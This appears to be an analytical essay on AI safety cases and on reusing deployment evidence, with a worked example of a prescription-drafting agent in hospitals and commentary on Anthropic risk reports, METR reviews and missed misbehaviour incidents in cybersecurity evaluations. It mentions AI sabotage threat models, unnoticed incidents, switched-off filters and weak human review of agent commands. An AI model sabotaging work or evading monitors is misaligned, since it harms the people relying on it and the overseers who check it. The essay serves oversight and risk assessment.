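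METR itself then relied on deployment experience. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It did so again when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had based much of that section on a small staff survey, and METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of very low risk on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds the published argument inadequate.

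METR reasonably took the later evidence into account. But in both cases, the evidence missing from the argument for release came from the release itself, and nobody can use such evidence before a launch.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave experience with earlier models less weight because Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability than previous releases. It also left out the risks from outside use, since only a small set of customers had access. This is a sound way to narrow a claim, provided the claim no longer applies once access widens.

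The April document has no table of conditions. Anthropic wrote instead that it would probably redo the analysis for any training run that could change the result. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that a passage about future models concerned only failures similar to those already found in Mythos Preview. A new analysis for each model may be safer than applying an old conclusion to a new model, but without a table, outsiders have no stated test for when the old conclusion stops applying.

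#### The August revision

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

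In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether a company that missed those incidents would notice other misbehavior. The incidents suggest that, for evaluations, the chance of detection was nearer the bottom of the table than the top, though they do not show that Anthropic monitored ordinary use equally badly.

People are sometimes wrong about the conditions a system is running under. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. A safety case that counts such filters as a safeguard depends on someone checking that they are on.

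### Rules for reusing old evidence

Functional-safety engineers, who work on electronics that must not fail dangerously, have written rules for this problem. The 2010 edition of their general standard, IEC 61508, allows a manufacturer to call a component "proven in use" only if the component has a clearly restricted and specified function. The manufacturer must also document that the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. These include the environment, the functions performed, the connected systems and human factors. Where the conditions differ, the manufacturer has to analyze the differences and test their effects.

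Under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a component at the strictest safety level needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without an observable incident. This record bounds the rate at one incident per billion hours with 70% confidence, because −ln(0.3) is about 1.2. The rule of three uses the same calculation with 95% confidence. The manufacturer must also examine every change to the component or its use.

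A general chat assistant does not meet the first requirement of IEC 61508, because nobody can specify a restricted function for a system that answers any question. An agent that can only draft prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs comes closer to meeting it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lightens some duties, for example by waiving some outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question, and know of no change in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that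 would be likely to raise that risk.

IEC 61508 focuses on the conditions of use, while the EU code mostly compares one model with another. If the company moved an unchanged model from the public to pharmacists, a comparison of models would miss most of the problems that a comparison of uses would reveal. The code has the narrower purpose of covering large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, which do not include wrong prescriptions. A developer that used its test for a hospital would therefore fail to account for the change in users from the public to pharmacists.

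### Safety cases that change with the data

A safety case has to be revised as conditions change. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a way to automate some of this revision. They borrow safety performance indicators from driverless cars. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim, and when it crosses a limit, the software flags the parts of the argument that need revision. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a method for deciding which defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) to investigate first. They found it hard to quantify confidence in a whole safety case, but trying to do so helped improve the argument.

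Current practice is slower. Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, and according to Mowshowitz, its mid-August report covered events only up to July 15. If the pharmacists' assistant changed weekly, a quarterly report could be a dozen versions out of date before the next one appeared.

Other critics object to safety cases in general. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her argument. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway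 because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

Automatic updates would not have fixed that safety case, because an indicator can only track an assumption that somebody has written down. Because of the 30-year record, any general indicator of safety would have stayed favorable until the day of the fire.

### One argument written badly and well

Suppose the company has logged 1.3 million conversations with the public and writes this:

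> There were no incidents in 1.3 million conversations, so the assistant is safe for hospital pharmacists.

The sentence may be true up to the comma. But the assistant gave seriously wrong advice in about one conversation in a thousand, so the same log contains roughly 1,300 such conversations. "No incidents" probably means that nobody reported an injury. The sentence also omits which model produced the record, who looked for failures and what they looked for. The record comes from chat, where the assistant could not enter prescriptions.

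A better version needs more evidence as well as better wording. Suppose the company wants three hospitals to use the assistant as an agent for six months. It will draft prescriptions, and a pharmacist will have to sign each one before it takes effect. The company has collected 3,000 tasks from a pilot in one of the hospitals and run them in a test copy of the hospital's records. It has also planted 300 wrong drafts for fictional patients to see how many the pharmacists would catch. The safety case could then begin like this:

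> From March 1 to August 31, 2027, in the three named hospitals, fewer than 2 in 10,000 tasks will end with a wrong prescription reaching a patient. The company is 90% confident in this figure if the assumptions below are true.

The figure comes from two measurements. Reviewers found no wrong drafts in the 3,000 test runs, so by the rule of three the rate of wrong drafts is below 10 per 10,000. If the reviewers would miss a tenth of them, the bound rises to about 11. Pharmacists missed 30 of the 300 planted errors, which gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 15%. The bound on harm is therefore

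11.1 × 0.15 = 1.7 per 10,000

Each measurement has a 5% chance of misleading the company, and the two doubts can add up to 10%.

This calculation does not use the 1.3 million conversations. The agent takes its doses from the hospital's own calculator, so the error rates from chat are weak evidence of how often the agent will make mistakes. The old log was still useful for choosing what to include in further tests, because it showed which questions were hard for the model.

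The claim rests on three main transport assumptions. The reviewers' 90% detection rate would need an entry of its own in a full document.

#### The assistant's behavior

> The company assumes that the assistant, given the same task and records, will behave in live use as it did in the test system, because both systems run the same frozen model, instructions and software. The evidence is an engineering check in which the company ran 500 tasks for fictional patients in both systems and found no wrong drafts in either. The check covered records of up to 200 pages from one hospital's database. If the assumption fails, the test results set no upper limit on how many drafts could be wrong, and up to 15% of tasks could end in harm even if pharmacists check as expected. The company reruns 200 fixed tasks every night and suspends the service if any draft is wrong. The assumption lapses when anyone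 changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the database software.

With only 200 tasks, the nightly signal is crude. The company would probably notice a failure rate of 1.5% or more by the next morning, but it could easily miss a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 10,000 tasks. The last sentence is therefore an important safeguard, but it has a commercial drawback because the company cannot improve the assistant in July without repeating the tests.

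#### The tasks

> Pharmacists will give the assistant the same kinds of task as in the pilot, in similar proportions. The company expects this because the three hospitals treat similar patients and use the same list of drugs. The evidence is observational and consists of 3,000 tasks drawn at random from the pilot. They came from adult wards, on day and night shifts, and included no chemotherapy. If 1% of tasks are of an untested kind and the assistant gets all of them wrong, up to 15 more wrong prescriptions per 10,000 tasks could reach patients. The software therefore refuses to draft prescriptions for children or for untested drugs, and a refusal rate above 2% prompts a review. The assumption lapses on August 31, or earlier if a new kind of ward joins.

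Here the company enforces part of the assumption instead of only monitoring whether it holds. Operators can often do this because they decide what the software permits. But a refusal rule can only exclude differences that the software can detect. If one of the new hospitals has many more patients with kidney disease, who need lower doses of common drugs, every task will pass the filter even though the mix of tasks has changed. The company should measure the share of patients with kidney disease before it starts.

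#### The pharmacists' checks

> The company assumes that pharmacists in all three hospitals will catch at least 85% of the assistant's wrong drafts. It expects this because pharmacists are trained to check prescriptions and must sign each one. The evidence is an eight-week experiment in which pharmacists missed 30 of 300 planted errors, with none of them receiving more than 20 drafts an hour. If nobody checks the drafts, about 11 wrong prescriptions per 10,000 tasks could reach patients. The company will plant another 100 errors every month, and if pharmacists miss 18 or more, it will again limit the assistant to giving advice. The assumption lapses after six months, or as soon as a hospital allows staff to approve drafts in batches.

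If pharmacists still miss 10% of errors, there is about a 1% chance that they will miss 18 or more in a month. If they have begun to miss 30%, the test will almost certainly reveal it. But the planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own errors, and pharmacists may learn to recognize the fictional patients.

This assumption looks the most likely of the three to fail. Anthropic's February report describes a similar problem among the company's own staff, who approve many of the commands that coding agents propose. Their review appears weak, probably because it so rarely finds anything malicious, and most users let the software approve code changes automatically. Pharmacists checking an assistant that makes one wrong draft in a thousand have the same reason to relax.

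Writing down the bounds lets a hospital see which risks it is accepting. If the checks stop working, the harm rate may rise from below 2 to about 11 per 10,000, a risk the hospital could reasonably tolerate for a month while it retrains staff. It should never tolerate the risk of the model changing, because there would then be no useful limit on the harm rate.

### Releasing in stages

The company could start with one hospital before adding the other two. In a staged release, it opens the assistant to a small group and examines the results before admitting more people. Each stage supplies data from the target itself. If the first hospital completed 15,000 independent tasks without harm, which would take 75 days at 200 tasks a day, the rule of three would put its rate of harm below 2 per 10,000, with no need to multiply one bound by another. The second hospital would still be a new target,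 but the company would then have a source that resembled it.

A team should fix the number of tasks and the limit on failures before a stage begins. If it instead checks the figures every week and expands after the first good week, it will usually find one before long.

Early users are seldom typical. In its pilot report, Anthropic observed that its staff use a new model more cautiously in the first few days and are especially inclined to report problems. Caution prevents some harms and eager reporting reveals more of the rest, so the first week's count can be too low or too high. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also analyzed conversations that outside users in a pilot had agreed to share. It found moderate differences from Opus 4.5, which varied with the evaluation method, and no significant unexpected concerns. People who share their conversations may differ from people who don't,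 just as hospitals that volunteer for a trial may be better staffed than the rest. A company deploying a system in hospitals could learn more from the first stage by including a hospital that is short of pharmacists.

Delayed harm is harder to deal with. Suppose a wrong dose causes kidney damage that takes eight weeks to show. After twelve weeks of steady use, the damage would have had time to show only for prescriptions from the first four weeks. If the hospital has completed 15,000 tasks, only 5,000 count as evidence about this kind of harm, and the bound is 6 per 10,000 instead of 2 per 10,000. The company can wait another eight weeks before it expands, or look for an earlier sign, such as abnormal blood tests.

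Even immediate harm can take a long time to discover. METR drew reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident, but the April incident at Anthropic was discovered only after about three months, even though the company had the transcripts. A stage should therefore last at least as long as the slowest serious harm takes to appear and be noticed.

### Can the list of assumptions ever end?

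A critic could object that nobody can list everything that might differ between two deployments. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's August report, which bases its argument on eight specific routes to catastrophe. He writes that if a developer names eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each, this shows little about a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if the developer had designed its defenses without those particular dangers in mind.

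The objection is right that the list will be incomplete, but it only needs to include assumptions whose failure could push the calculated result past the limit. One measurement of a late step can cover many causes that nobody has listed. For example, the color of the hospital's screens could matter, but only by changing how well pharmacists check, and the planted errors already measure that.

The author can also estimate the chance that something unlisted will break the argument. If an assessor puts that chance at 5%, the guaranteed confidence falls from 90% to 85%. Anthropic did something similar in August without using numbers, when it raised its rating because of uncertainty rather than a specific new danger.

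After each incident, the company can test the list by recording whether the cause was on it. Anthropic's switched-off filters and unintended internet access both involved settings that people wrongly believed were in force. A developer learning from these cases would add an entry stating that the live settings match the document, with a daily automatic check as the signal.

### The price of stating assumptions openly

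A company also has a selfish reason to stay vague. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers find it safer to cite threats than assumptions, and the same is true of developers. If Anthropic had written only that "monitoring may not detect all misbehavior", nobody could have proved that claim wrong.

Anthropic's experience shows that disclosing assumptions can expose a developer to criticism. Its 2025 pilot report included the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. The 2026 version omitted this condition, and METR listed the omission as a significant issue and asked Anthropic to restore it. METR could easily compare the two versions because the earlier table was public. Casar's office likewise based the criticism in its letter on dates that Anthropic had supplied.

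But METR's objection also identified a real gap, since the argument about sabotage at other AI companies becomes much weaker if one of them uses Claude heavily. Candor also brought the company some credit along with the criticism. Mowshowitz disputes many of the August report's arguments, but he thought moderately better of the company after reading it because it disclosed so much that it could have kept to itself.

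Buyers can further change the company's incentive. If the hospital's contract requires a bound, a warning signal and an expiry date for every assumption, the company can't win the sale by only listing threats.
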